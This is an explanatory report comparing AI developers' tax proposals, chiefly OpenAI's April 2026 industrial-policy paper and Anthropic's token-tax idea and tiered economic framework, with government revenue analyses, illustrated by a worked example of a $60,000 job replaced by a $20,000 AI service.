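# Taxes on automated labour: what AI developers propose and how government plans compare

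## Why could automation weaken the taxes that pay for government?

A tax on automated labour applies to work that software or machines do in place of paid people, or to the companies that sell or use such technology. Since 2025, the heads of leading AI developers, the companies that build and sell large AI models, have warned that their products may cause large-scale displacement, meaning that people lose jobs, hours or pay because a machine or an AI system does the work. Some have proposed taxes on their own industry to pay for the consequences, and legislators in several countries have proposed their own plans.

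Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing people's pay. If automation shrinks pay as a share of the economy, tax revenue may not keep pace with economic growth. The size of the shortfall depends on how heavily governments tax the profits that replace pay, and on whether displaced workers find other work.

### Where the money comes from

A tax base is what a tax is charged on, such as wages, profits or sales. The US federal government relies mostly on wages. Its payroll tax, which employers and workers split equally, is charged on wages and funds Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). Its individual income tax covers most kinds of income but collects mainly from wages. The corporate income tax, charged on company profits, brings in much less. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which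 prepares budget projections for Congress, projects total revenue of $5.6 trillion in fiscal year 2026, including $2.75 trillion from individual income taxes, $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes and $404 billion from corporate income taxes.

Estimates of the share of federal revenue that depends on labour vary with what is counted as tax on labour. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study from the research institute RAND, put the share at 84% for 2024 by adding all individual income tax to all payroll tax. That is too high, since people also pay income tax on dividends and business earnings. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, excluded the roughly one-fifth of income tax that comes from business and investment income and arrived at about three quarters. Their figure still includes tax on retirement income, so the share that comes from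 current wages must be somewhat lower.

Taxes on wages raise more than taxes on profits partly because wages are a larger base. CBO puts wages and salaries at 42% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 and domestic corporate profits at 11.1%. The government also takes less from each dollar of profit. CBO's revenue figures imply that payroll tax alone takes about 14 cents per dollar of wages, while corporate tax takes about 12 cents per dollar of profit. Corporate receipts also fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while income and payroll receipts rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

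Other rich countries also depend on taxing pay. Personal income tax supplies over half of all tax revenue in Denmark and around 40% in the United States, counting state and local taxes, according to *Tax revenue context* from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Germany, France and the Netherlands rely more on social security contributions, their version of the payroll tax. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) puts income tax at about 46% of Canada's revenue, citing the Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with AI's economic effects. Corporate tax averaged only 11.9% of revenue across OECD countries in 2023, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025).

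Most of these countries have a value-added tax, which gives them some cushion if automation weakens other taxes. About 170 countries charge this tax on sales at each stage of production, and consumers usually end up paying it. It raises money when people spend, whether their income comes from a job or from shares. American states charge sales taxes, but the federal government has no equivalent.

### One job, before and after

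In 2026, a worker with a $60,000 salary and the employer each pay 6.2% for Social Security on earnings up to $184,500 (Social Security Administration, *Automatic Determinations*) and 1.45% for Medicare (The Tax Adviser, *Social Security wage base and COLA announced for 2026*). Together they pay 15.3%, or $9,180. If the worker is single, has no children and takes the standard deduction, federal income tax adds about $5,000, so the government collects about $14,200 a year from this job. The job costs the employer $64,590, which is the salary plus the employer's half of the payroll tax.

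Now suppose the employer cuts the job and buys an AI service that does the same work for $20,000 a year. The government loses the full $14,200 in tax on the job. But the employer's costs fall by $44,590, and if its prices and sales stay the same, that saving becomes profit, taxed at the 21% corporate rate. Assume the AI provider spends $15,000 of its $20,000 on computing, electricity and staff, and keeps $5,000 as profit.

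| Federal tax | Worker does the job | AI service does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax, employer's half | $4,590 | $0 |
| Payroll tax, worker's half | $4,590 | $0 |
| Worker's income tax | about $5,000 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the employer's extra profit | $0 | $9,364 |
| Corporate tax on the provider's profit | $0 | $1,050 |
| Total | about $14,200 | about $10,400 |

The government is about $3,800 a year worse off. The loss is larger for Social Security and Medicare, because payroll tax funds those programmes while corporate tax goes to the general budget.

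This sum is simplified, and several of its assumptions could push the answer either way. It leaves out the taxes that the provider's staff and suppliers pay, and the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and on gains from selling shares, which has a top federal rate of 23.8%. Much of this shareholder income is never taxed at that rate. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that retirement accounts and charitable endowments own a large part of American capital and shelter it from tax. Owners can also put off capital gains tax for as long as they hold their shares, and heirs escape it on gains made before they inherit.

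Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the effective tax rate on capital income from AI. They combined the 21% corporate rate with a 9% effective rate on capital gains, which allows for deferral and inheritance, to get 28% on income from existing assets and on unusually high profits. New investment that only just covers its cost of funding is taxed at about 10%, since CBO puts the rate on new equipment at around 6%. Assuming that AI's capital income is split evenly between the two kinds, they got an average of 19%, which they cut to 15% to allow for evasion. By comparison, households in the top fifth of the income distribution, who own most capital, pay 25.9% on their income as a whole.

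At 28%, the government collects about $13,900 on the $49,590 of profit in the example, almost what it got from the worker. At 15% it collects about $7,400, roughly half. The rate depends on what kind of profit AI produces, but deductions also matter. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of equipment and research (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so an AI provider that spends heavily on chips and research may owe no corporate tax for years.

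Competition has an even larger effect. If every firm in an industry buys the same $20,000 service and cuts its prices to win customers, the $44,590 saving goes to customers and the employer has no extra profit to tax. The corporate tax in the table falls from $10,400 to the $1,050 paid by the provider. Price and Suresh considered this in a separate scenario, where AI is available at or near the cost of running it, and found that cheap AI could cut corporate tax receipts as well as wage taxes. In the opposite scenario, where a few owners of AI keep most of the replaced wages as profit, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

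The revenue loss also depends on the worker's salary. Income tax rates rise with income, up to 37%, so losing a well-paid office job costs the Treasury far more than losing a low-paid one. Dynan and colleagues point out that some displaced workers may earn so little that their average income tax rate is near or below the rate on capital, in which case shifting their income to capital would cost the Treasury little. Price and Suresh instead expect AI to replace highly paid white-collar work, which would reduce revenue disproportionately.

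### From one job to the federal budget

The economy-wide measure that corresponds to the example is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Automation can raise national income while lowering the labour share. The first change tends to increase tax revenue, and the second tends to reduce it.

In July 2026, economists John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, modelled how AI-driven growth and a falling labour share would affect federal revenue. They found that slow growth from AI would barely change revenue in 2030. With rapid growth of 3.3% a year and a falling labour share, revenue would rise by $216 billion, Axios reported. The gain would be about twice as large if the labour share stayed at its 2026 level, according to an excerpt in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax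 System* (2026). In this model, automation therefore reduces the gain from growth, but revenue still rises. CBO projects a 2030 deficit of $2.2 trillion, about ten times the $216 billion gain.

Dynan and colleagues looked 30 years ahead and found the same pattern. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than CBO expects, unemployment ends up two points higher, the share of adults in the labour force falls by four points, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Federal debt would still be lower than CBO projects, by 49% of GDP. If workers in the top fifth shared in the extra income, it would be lower by 94% of GDP. Even the 49% reduction may be overstated. In the mildest scenario, where everyone gains in proportion, debt falls by 39% of GDP, but 30 points of that come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy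 and only two from higher revenue. Lawmakers have usually let much of that spending keep pace with GDP, so Dynan and colleagues call the improvement partly illusory. They also did not try to count the tax lost when existing pay turns into profit, as in the $60,000 example.

Price and Suresh did count it, and they found a much worse effect on the budget. They simulated both the replacement of all human labour and a transition in which AI displaces 10% of workers. Even if the displaced workers look for and find new jobs with similar pay, the shock to the budget would equal that of a recession. These results conflict less with those of Dynan and colleagues than they seem to, because Dynan and colleagues study what happens to the income AI adds, while Price and Suresh study what happens to the wages it removes. Korinek and Lockwood note that spending could also rise just when revenue weakens,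 because displaced workers need retraining and income support.

### The case that existing taxes are enough

All this assumes that workers don't replace their lost pay. In the example, a new job paying a little over $21,000 a year would bring in enough payroll and income tax to close the $3,800 gap, and a job at the old salary would leave the government well ahead. If AI makes goods cheaper, one would also expect new jobs, since customers could spend their savings on other things, some of which take people to make. CBO said in 2024 that AI might create tasks and jobs as well as remove them, and that it could raise or lower federal revenue. Economists still disagree about how much displacement AI has caused so far.

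In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, written for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Long (2026) estimated how far labour's share of income would have to fall to reduce revenue. Starting from 57%, it would have to drop to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall below the previous year's level. For revenue to stay down, the share would have to keep falling, to about 47% in the second year and 21% by the tenth. Between the 1950s and 2023, it mostly stayed between 57% and 64%, even as computers and the internet arrived.

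The historical record supports that argument better than the model does. The model tests only whether revenue falls in dollars from one year to the next. That is a low bar, because CBO expects federal spending to rise by about 4% between 2026 and 2027, so the deficit would grow even if revenue held steady. In one respect, though, the model is biased against the argument, because it subtracts the lost tax on wages but adds nothing for the tax on the profits that replace them.

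A related view is that the tax system can cope even if jobs disappear. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, another think tank, told Bloomberg Government: "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them." On this view, AI's gains will appear as profits, capital gains, spending or property, all of which governments already tax. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites Loudoun County, Virginia, which lowered the tax burden on its residents in 2025 partly because its data centres paid so much property tax. The difficulty is passing new or higher taxes. Holtz-Eakin himself doubts that Congress will raise the tax on capital gains, and Bloomberg Government describes a new US consumption tax as politically unpopular.

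### Raising revenue and slowing displacement

People who want a tax on AI may have either of two aims, which call for different taxes. They may want to raise money to replace lost wage taxes or support displaced workers, or they may want to slow displacement by making automation more expensive.

Many of the proposals are excise taxes, which are taxes on the sale or use of a particular product, such as petrol or cigarettes. For AI, the product is often sold in tokens, the small units of text or data that a model processes. A 10% excise tax on the $20,000 service in the example would add $2,000 to the employer's bill. The employer would still save over $42,000 by replacing the worker, so the tax would raise money without saving the job. A rate of about 24% would make up the whole $3,800 loss, after the employer deducts the tax from its profits. To save the job, the tax would have to more than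 triple the price of the service, and then nobody would buy it and the tax would raise nothing.

If the AI service instead costs $60,000, nearly as much as the worker, the same 10% tax is enough to make the employer choose the worker. The government then collects no excise tax but keeps the $14,200 in wage taxes. The effect of a single rate therefore depends on the cost gap between the AI service and the worker, and a legislator who sets the rate needs to know how large that gap usually is.

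In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a 2026 commentary for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel describe the same conflict for the tax as a whole. If it sharply cuts the use of AI, it shrinks its own base, and if it raises substantial revenue, it probably does little to slow AI down. They prefer to tax capital income more heavily across the board. A tax on windfall profits would come closest to escaping the conflict, since it takes money that a company did not need to invest. For the same reason, it does nothing to protect jobs, and Gordon and Patel say any real revenue from it may be years away.

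## What has OpenAI proposed?

OpenAI set out its ideas on tax in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper published on April 6, 2026. The company calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers them as a starting point for discussion. Its list of the proposals, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes "Modernize the tax base" alongside affordable access to AI, audits of the most capable models and a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens.

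Angelo (2026) quotes OpenAI's tax proposal, a single long sentence, in the Fortune article *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. OpenAI suggests that policymakers could raise more tax revenue from capital through "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", taxes on corporate income, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". They could also explore "taxes related to automated labor".

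### Why OpenAI wants a different tax base

OpenAI argues that AI may increase corporate profits and capital gains while wages shrink, so that payroll tax brings in less. This "could erode the tax base that funds core programs", it wrote, as quoted in InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets*. The programmes it names are Social Security, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), SNAP (help with buying food) and housing assistance.

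Of these four, only Social Security depends directly on payroll tax. The federal government pays for SNAP, housing assistance and its share of Medicaid out of the general budget, which corporate tax also funds. Those programmes are in danger only if total revenue falls short, and the Budget Lab at Yale found that rapid growth from AI would raise total revenue even if labour's share of income fell. OpenAI does not name Medicare, although payroll tax pays for much of it.

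Money from higher taxes on capital gains or company profits goes to the general budget, so Congress would have to pass another law to move any of it into Social Security.

OpenAI compares the present with the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when the United States introduced its federal income tax (1913) and payroll tax (1935). Angelo reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that a senior Republican had said to him that capital would end up with far too much leverage. Altman (2021) had already proposed taxing capital, through taxes on companies and land, in *Moore's Law for Everything*.

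### The four kinds of tax

OpenAI's sentence on these taxes gives no rate, income threshold or starting date. In its one-line summary, OpenAI calls more vaguely for shifting tax systems "toward capital and AI-driven gains". OpenAI is much more specific about working hours. According to The Decoder, it proposes that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay and keep it if productivity holds up.

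**Capital gains.** The top federal rate is 23.8% on gains from selling shares and other assets, and 37% on salaries. OpenAI does not define "the top" or give a new rate. By contrast, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla proposed in March 2026 to tax all income at the same rates and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax, according to Fortune (2026). If the top rate on gains rose to 37% and the 3.8% surtax on investment income stayed in place, a wealthy investor would owe $408,000 on a $1 million gain instead of $238,000.

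A higher rate would still miss the gains of founders and early investors who never sell. Congress could tax those gains when the owner dies, or every year as the shares rise. OpenAI's phrase is broad enough to cover either change but mentions neither.

It is clear who would pay a higher corporate income tax, because companies already file returns and pay 21% on their profits. The size of the increase is an open question. In the example of the $60,000 worker and the $20,000 AI service, the corporate rate would have to rise to about 29% for the government to recover all the tax it used to collect from the job.

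That increase would apply to every profitable company, including those that had automated nothing. But it would not tax profits offset by deductions or savings that competition forces companies to pass on to customers.

The phrase "sustained AI-driven returns" is the hardest to interpret. "Sustained" suggests profits that stay unusually high for years, which would make the measure a kind of excess profits tax. Such a tax sets a normal return on investment and charges extra on anything above it. If the normal return were 8%, a company that had invested $100 billion could earn $8 billion without paying the extra tax. If it earned $20 billion, it would pay the extra tax on the other $12 billion.

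Congress would have to decide how many years make a return "sustained", and how to separate AI profits from advertising profits at a company like Google. It would also have to decide whether to tax only AI developers or also chipmakers and firms that cut their costs with AI. A developer that was still losing money would owe nothing, even if its products had replaced many workers. OpenAI wrote "measures", so it may have meant something other than a tax, such as a royalty or a payment in shares.

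OpenAI suggests only that governments explore taxes "related to" automated labour, and it keeps these separate from taxes on capital. That wording leaves room for very different designs. Employers would pay if Congress charged them for each worker they replaced or reduced their deductions for labour-saving equipment. Congress could also impose a token tax, which is a tax on the use of AI models, charged by the token or as a percentage of the price. The AI developer would probably send the money to the Treasury and try to recover it from customers.

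### Is it a robot tax?

A robot tax is any tax meant to make replacing a worker with a machine carry a tax burden similar to that on wages. Several news outlets read OpenAI's paper as a proposal for one. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s Plan to Save Your Job* used the term in its headline and said that OpenAI wants to tax automated workers the same way as human employees. Taken literally, that would mean charging $9,180 a year in payroll tax on the software that replaced the $60,000 worker, but OpenAI's sentence is not that specific.

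Taxes on capital gains and corporate profits are not taxes on automated labour, because investors and companies owe them whether or not a machine has replaced anyone. "Taxes related to automated labor" could be, depending on their design. A 10% token tax on the $20,000 service would be a tax on automated labour, but it would come to less than a quarter of the payroll tax on the job.

Other reports make smaller errors. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* treats that tax as one of the targeted measures on AI returns, although OpenAI lists the two separately. Gadget Review says the tax money would go into the public wealth fund, while OpenAI's summary says the tax change is meant to sustain public programmes. Most of the coverage replaces OpenAI's "could" and "exploring" with "calls for". Altman told Axios that the paper was a starting point and not a prescription, according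 to The Next Web (2026).

### Paying companies to keep workers

OpenAI would pair the taxes with wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train their workers. It likens these to existing policies that support research and development, according to PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base*, an article for trainee accountants. In the United States, the main such policy is the research tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of its research spending from its tax bill. Under the simpler of its two formulas, the credit is 14% of the company's research spending above half its average for the previous three years.

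If Congress copied that formula for wages, a company with a steady payroll of $10 million would get 14% of $5 million, or $700,000 a year. Cutting its payroll to $7 million by automating would reduce the credit to $280,000 in the first year, a loss of $420,000. The loss would then shrink as the smaller payroll fed into the three-year average. By the fourth year the credit would be $490,000, only $210,000 a year less than before the cut.

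A $3 million payroll cut equals the pay of 50 workers earning $60,000 each. Replacing them with the $20,000 service would save the employer about $2.2 million a year, so a credit of this size would not change the decision. Such a credit could save jobs only where AI costs nearly as much as the workers.

Companies that never planned to cut jobs would also receive the credit, and the government would have to fund it from the new taxes. The taxes on capital are meant to raise money and the credit is meant to slow displacement, so a more generous credit would require Congress to raise more from the taxes. The tax on automated labour that OpenAI suggests exploring could serve either purpose.

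### Benefits that expand automatically

To help displaced workers, OpenAI proposes that governments first make sure existing programmes such as unemployment insurance, SNAP and Social Security work properly at scale. Governments would then set up extra support, including cash, training and wage insurance, that expands when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds". Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job. At a 50% rate, a worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year.

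The thresholds are triggers, measured conditions that automatically start or raise a benefit. American unemployment insurance already has one, which lets people claim extra weeks of benefit when unemployment in their state passes a set level. OpenAI's version is harder to build because its threshold concerns disruption caused by AI, and an unemployment rate doesn't show why people lost their jobs.

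*Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, a response from the think tank Searchlight, identifies a related weakness. OpenAI describes a "package of temporary, expanded safety nets" for workers who suffer "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight compares this to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme that helped people who lost their jobs to foreign trade, but only after the Labor Department had certified that trade was to blame. Will Raderman of Searchlight and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center, another think tank, want Congress to expand the programmes that serve unemployed workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. That would also remove the need to measure AI's share of job losses.

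Triggers matter less if Congress acts quickly in a crisis. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) cites the 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief as examples, but notes that OpenAI's ideas may not be on the legislative agenda yet. Both of those shocks arrived within weeks, however, and displacement spread over several years might never create similar urgency.

In OpenAI's summary, the thresholds trigger increases in benefits but not in taxes. If displacement passed a threshold, spending would rise immediately, but Congress would have to act to raise the revenue to pay for it.

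### Since April

Altman's best-known move since the paper is OpenAI's reported offer to the US government of 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion. The Financial Times reported the offer in July, and Altman has also discussed public stakes with Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل* (2026), a Persian-language copy of a Euronews article. OpenAI's (2026) policy agenda, published on June 3, has a separate section on workforce and economic transition.

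Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said in June that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had begun to retreat from their predictions of massive job losses. Sacks was arguing against government stakes in AI companies at the time, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, the retreat weakens the case for a tax on automated labour more than the case for taxes on profits and capital gains, which raise money whatever happens to jobs.

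An OpenAI executive called Social Security "accounting fraud" and wanted to dismantle it, according to *Top OpenAI Executive Labels Social Security a ‘Fraud’ That Must be Dismantled* (2026), an August article on the progressive news site Common Dreams. The remark was not a company proposal, and it is very different from how the paper discusses Social Security, which OpenAI had put first on its list of programmes at risk.

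OpenAI has left much of the detail to outside researchers. With the paper it offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and by June 9 it had received more than 400 responses. The application form, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), asked organisations which of the ideas they would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". In August the company chose 14 projects, which share $1 million in cash (about $71,000 each on average) and the credits. The American recipients come from across the political spectrum, according to Chalfant's *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026).

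Some of the projects address parts missing from the safety-net plan. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link measurable signs of disruption to policy responses. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes, so no one has to prove why a particular person lost a job.

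The grant that deals most directly with tax went to the Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank. Ten weeks earlier, one of its analysts had argued in the Fortune article *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Muresiano, 2026) that special taxes on tokens and computing power would damage a tax code that has coped with past upheavals. The foundation will study how AI could change the shares of tax revenue that come from wages, profits and capital gains, and will report in 2027.

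It will judge the options partly on neutrality, the principle that taxes should not favour one activity over another. A tax on automated labour looks bad by that standard because it singles out one way of getting work done. It looks better if the comparison includes existing taxes, which already take more from wages than from the equipment that replaces workers.

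## What has Anthropic proposed?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named a possible rate for a tax on AI almost a year before OpenAI published its paper. In an interview published on May 28, 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. One response he suggested was a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue a developer earned each time a customer used a model and redistribute it "in some way".

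### The 3% token tax

The token tax Amodei described is an excise tax on the developer's revenue, charged as a percentage of the price rather than per token. On the $20,000 AI service in the earlier example, it would be $600 a year. Companies would deduct it from their taxable profits, so the government would gain about $470, an eighth of the $3,800 it loses when the service replaces the $60,000 worker. The employer would still save almost $44,000, so a 3% tax can raise money but gives hardly any employers a reason to keep a worker.

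An AI developer would owe this tax even in a year when it made a loss, unlike a tax on excess profits.

Amodei said the tax was "not in my economic interest" but would be "a reasonable solution to the problem". He also expected the wider response to involve "taxes on people like me". Axios added that a token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects. He did not say when the tax should start, whether it would cover sales abroad or who would receive the money.

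That September, at an Axios event in Washington, he said only that "maybe you might want to tax the AI companies" and mentioned no rate, according to Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025). Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, objected at the same event that people who expect the government to look after every displaced worker underestimate how resourceful workers and companies are.

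### Nine ideas from outside economists

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, published on October 14, 2025, collects nine policy ideas, mostly from outside researchers, and sorts them by how badly AI disrupts work. Some would make sense in nearly any scenario. Others suit a moderate scenario, in which large parts of the workforce measurably lose jobs or pay, and the rest suit a faster one with dramatic job losses.

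Anthropic lists taxes on tokens and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) under the moderate scenario. It says these taxes could offset the harm that rapid automation does to displaced workers and pay for programmes to help them.

The idea came from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who would choose between the two taxes based on who is buying. While people remain the main consumers, a tax on the tokens they buy reaches most AI sales. If AI systems came to use up much of the economy's resources, a tax on human customers would miss that activity, and a tax on compute might work better. But a compute tax would distort investment by raising the price of the equipment the economy uses to grow. Korinek and Lockwood accept this distortion only because few other ways of capturing the gains might remain.

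Several other ideas in the paper involve tax:

- David Gamage, a tax expert, would close gaps that let large partnerships avoid company-level tax, and would tax multinationals according to where their customers are. Anthropic lists this among the ideas for nearly all scenarios.
- Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outline a programme for displaced workers that would start at about $700 million a year. If it had to grow, a tax on the AI revenue of companies above a certain market value could fund it.
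- For the fastest scenario, the options include a value-added tax and Gamage's low-rate tax on business wealth.

Anthropic cautions that the nine ideas don't necessarily represent its positions. It did say that token and compute taxes "deserve serious study", although they would cut its revenue and profits. Endorsing research into these taxes falls short of what Amodei had told Axios five months earlier.

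### Amodei's essays of 2026

In his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January 2026, Amodei turned from a levy on sales to progressive taxation, which takes a larger share from those with higher incomes. He wrote that the tax could be general or could single out AI companies. Fortune interpreted the second option as a tax on outsize profits. A flat 3% levy, by contrast, takes the same share of revenue from a struggling developer as from a hugely profitable one.

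Amodei argued that extreme inequality would morally justify a more robust tax policy. His practical argument was that billionaires who refuse to support a good version will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He opposed poorly designed taxes but did not explain what a well-designed one would look like.

Amodei says more about when taxes would become necessary in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that governments usually hesitate to redistribute because growth is fragile, but that powerful AI might make growth fast and robust while replacing many workers. Sharing the gains would then be harder than producing them. He concludes that governments should accept some inefficiency in programmes that protect jobs, because AI's productivity gains would probably cover the cost.

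In the essay, he discusses new taxes only for the case where displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour. He writes that governments could then finance a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, through "taxes on relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax". He gives no rate for either.

The tax's reach depends heavily on which companies count as "relevant". In the earlier example, the AI provider earns $5,000 in profit from the service, while the employer that buys it saves $44,590. Taxing only AI developers would miss most of that gain, while taxing every company that saves money with AI would reach it but look much more like a general increase in corporate tax.

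Some headlines made the proposal sound firmer than it was. Bloomberg Law covered the essay under the headline *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, though the article itself includes Amodei's condition about permanent job losses. Fortune ran an Associated Press report as *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026). Neither Amodei nor the company had proposed a specific tax that June.

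### Three tiers of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay, and it is the fullest account of what the company itself wants from the US government. The framework sorts policies into three tiers by the unemployment rate, which Anthropic chose because people understand it and the government measures it regularly.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
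| Unemployment | about 5%, with heavy turnover between jobs | about 10% | above historical peaks |
| Main measures | wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants, easier occupational licensing, universal capital accounts | longer unemployment insurance, basic-needs payments, support for hard-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement | long-term income support, new ways of sharing wealth, public spending on care and other human-facing work |
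| New taxes | none | none | candidates only |

Anthropic does not put a number on "historical peaks". The monthly US unemployment rate reached 14.8% in April 2020, the highest in a series that began in 1948, while estimates for 1933 are around 25%. A rate of 16% would be above the 2020 peak but far below the 1933 estimates.

Anthropic's trigger is an unemployment rate, so governments don't have to work out which job losses AI caused, as they would with OpenAI's thresholds. But an ordinary recession could also trigger Tier 2; unemployment reached 10% in October 2009. That does little harm if the response is longer unemployment insurance, which helps in any recession, but it matters more if the response is to restrict automation. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work and those who keep their jobs at lower pay, so Anthropic asks governments to watch wages, underemployment,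 labour force participation and the labour share as well.

By this measure the United States was in Tier 1 in late 2026, with unemployment at 4.1% in September. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

Tier 2 centres on unemployment insurance. The existing trigger for extra weeks of benefit dates from 1970. Anthropic says it can act too late and differently from state to state, which has forced Congress to pass emergency extensions several times. The company suggests an automatic extension that works the same way in every state. It cites research showing that longer benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage them from looking for work.

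People whose benefits ran out would get a monthly basic-needs payment, as would new entrants to the labour market who could show that they had searched for a job without success. Those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as child care or infrastructure, would receive more. In Tier 3, payments would last longer and benefits would depend less on each person's old salary and move towards a common floor, so a displaced lawyer and a displaced receptionist might eventually receive the same amount.

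### Does wage insurance pay for itself?

The government would pay for the wage insurance in Tier 1, which would be temporary and capped. It might cost very little, because someone who accepts a $40,000 job sooner stops claiming unemployment benefit and starts paying tax. If the benefit is $450 a week, the government gains about $620 for each week cut from the search, including roughly $170 in payroll and income tax. At $10,000 a year, as in the earlier example of a fall from $60,000, one year of payments breaks even if it brings the worker back to work about 16 weeks earlier. The government would also pay people who would have taken the same job just as quickly, so the average reduction in search time across all claimants has to reach about 16 weeks.

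Anthropic cites *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* by Hyman and colleagues (2024) in favour of the policy. They studied an American scheme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. They found that it got people back to work, and that savings on benefits and extra income tax covered its cost. The study is good evidence for older workers who already had a salary, but we can learn little from it about graduates who never find a first job, the group Amodei worries about most.

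Anthropic also acknowledges less encouraging evidence from abroad, citing Bloom and colleagues (2001) on a Canadian trial and Brussig and colleagues (2006) on a German scheme. Given all this evidence, the policy looks worth trying, though it may not be free.

Wage insurance also works only while there are lower-paid jobs to take, because people have to find a job to claim it. Anthropic warns that some early measures could do harm in an economy with permanently less work, because they strengthen the link between income and employment. That warning is hard to reconcile with its proposal to make wage insurance more generous in Tier 3, with higher caps and a longer duration.

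### Paying employers to redeploy workers

Anthropic's retention credit would last several years and go to companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. OpenAI's incentive would reward keeping and training workers more generally. A modest credit is more effective when workers change roles. An employer who keeps the $60,000 worker in the old job gives up a saving of $44,590, but one who buys the AI service and moves the worker to a new role gets the output of both. If the new role is worth $50,000 a year to the company and the worker costs $64,590, a credit of about $15,000 is enough to make keeping the worker worthwhile.

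However, the condition would be hard to enforce, because a company could rename a job or claim the credit for a transfer it had already planned.

The research behind the credit is less direct than the research on wage insurance. Anthropic cites Lehr and Restrepo (2023) and Beraja and Zorzi (2025) for the claim that such incentives can reduce harm to workers, but both are economic models of gradual change, not trials of a tax credit. The closest real-world evidence is Giupponi and Landais (2023), a study of Italian subsidies for companies that cut hours in a recession instead of dismissing people. The subsidies preserved jobs during the shock but also kept low-productivity firms going. Anthropic also expects problems with employers who ignore the rules and with fraud, citing Beebe (2023) on abuse of a pandemic relief programme.

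The 2025 options paper contained a simpler alternative from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who pointed out that American companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but face restrictions when they deduct the cost of training workers. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately and would lift the $5,250 limit on tax-free help with education. This would correct a bias in the tax code, and no official would have to judge whether a role is new.

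### Why one firm can't slow down alone

Anthropic says it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement at individual firms if displacement reached Tier 2 levels and happened faster than the economy could adapt. The same rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

For example, one of two competing accountancy firms might replace a bookkeeper paid $60,000 with the $20,000 service, while the other keeps its bookkeeper at a total cost of $64,590. The first firm can then cut its prices by up to $44,590 for each bookkeeper it replaces and still earn as much as before. Customers move to the first firm, the second shrinks, and the second firm's bookkeeper may lose the job anyway. A rule that binds both firms removes the price advantage of automating first.

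The argument is strongest where companies sell similar things and customers can easily switch, and weaker where a company can use the freed time to offer something new, as Anthropic urges its customers to do. It also applies across borders. If American rules slowed only American firms, foreign competitors could take their business, at least in services that companies can sell from abroad.

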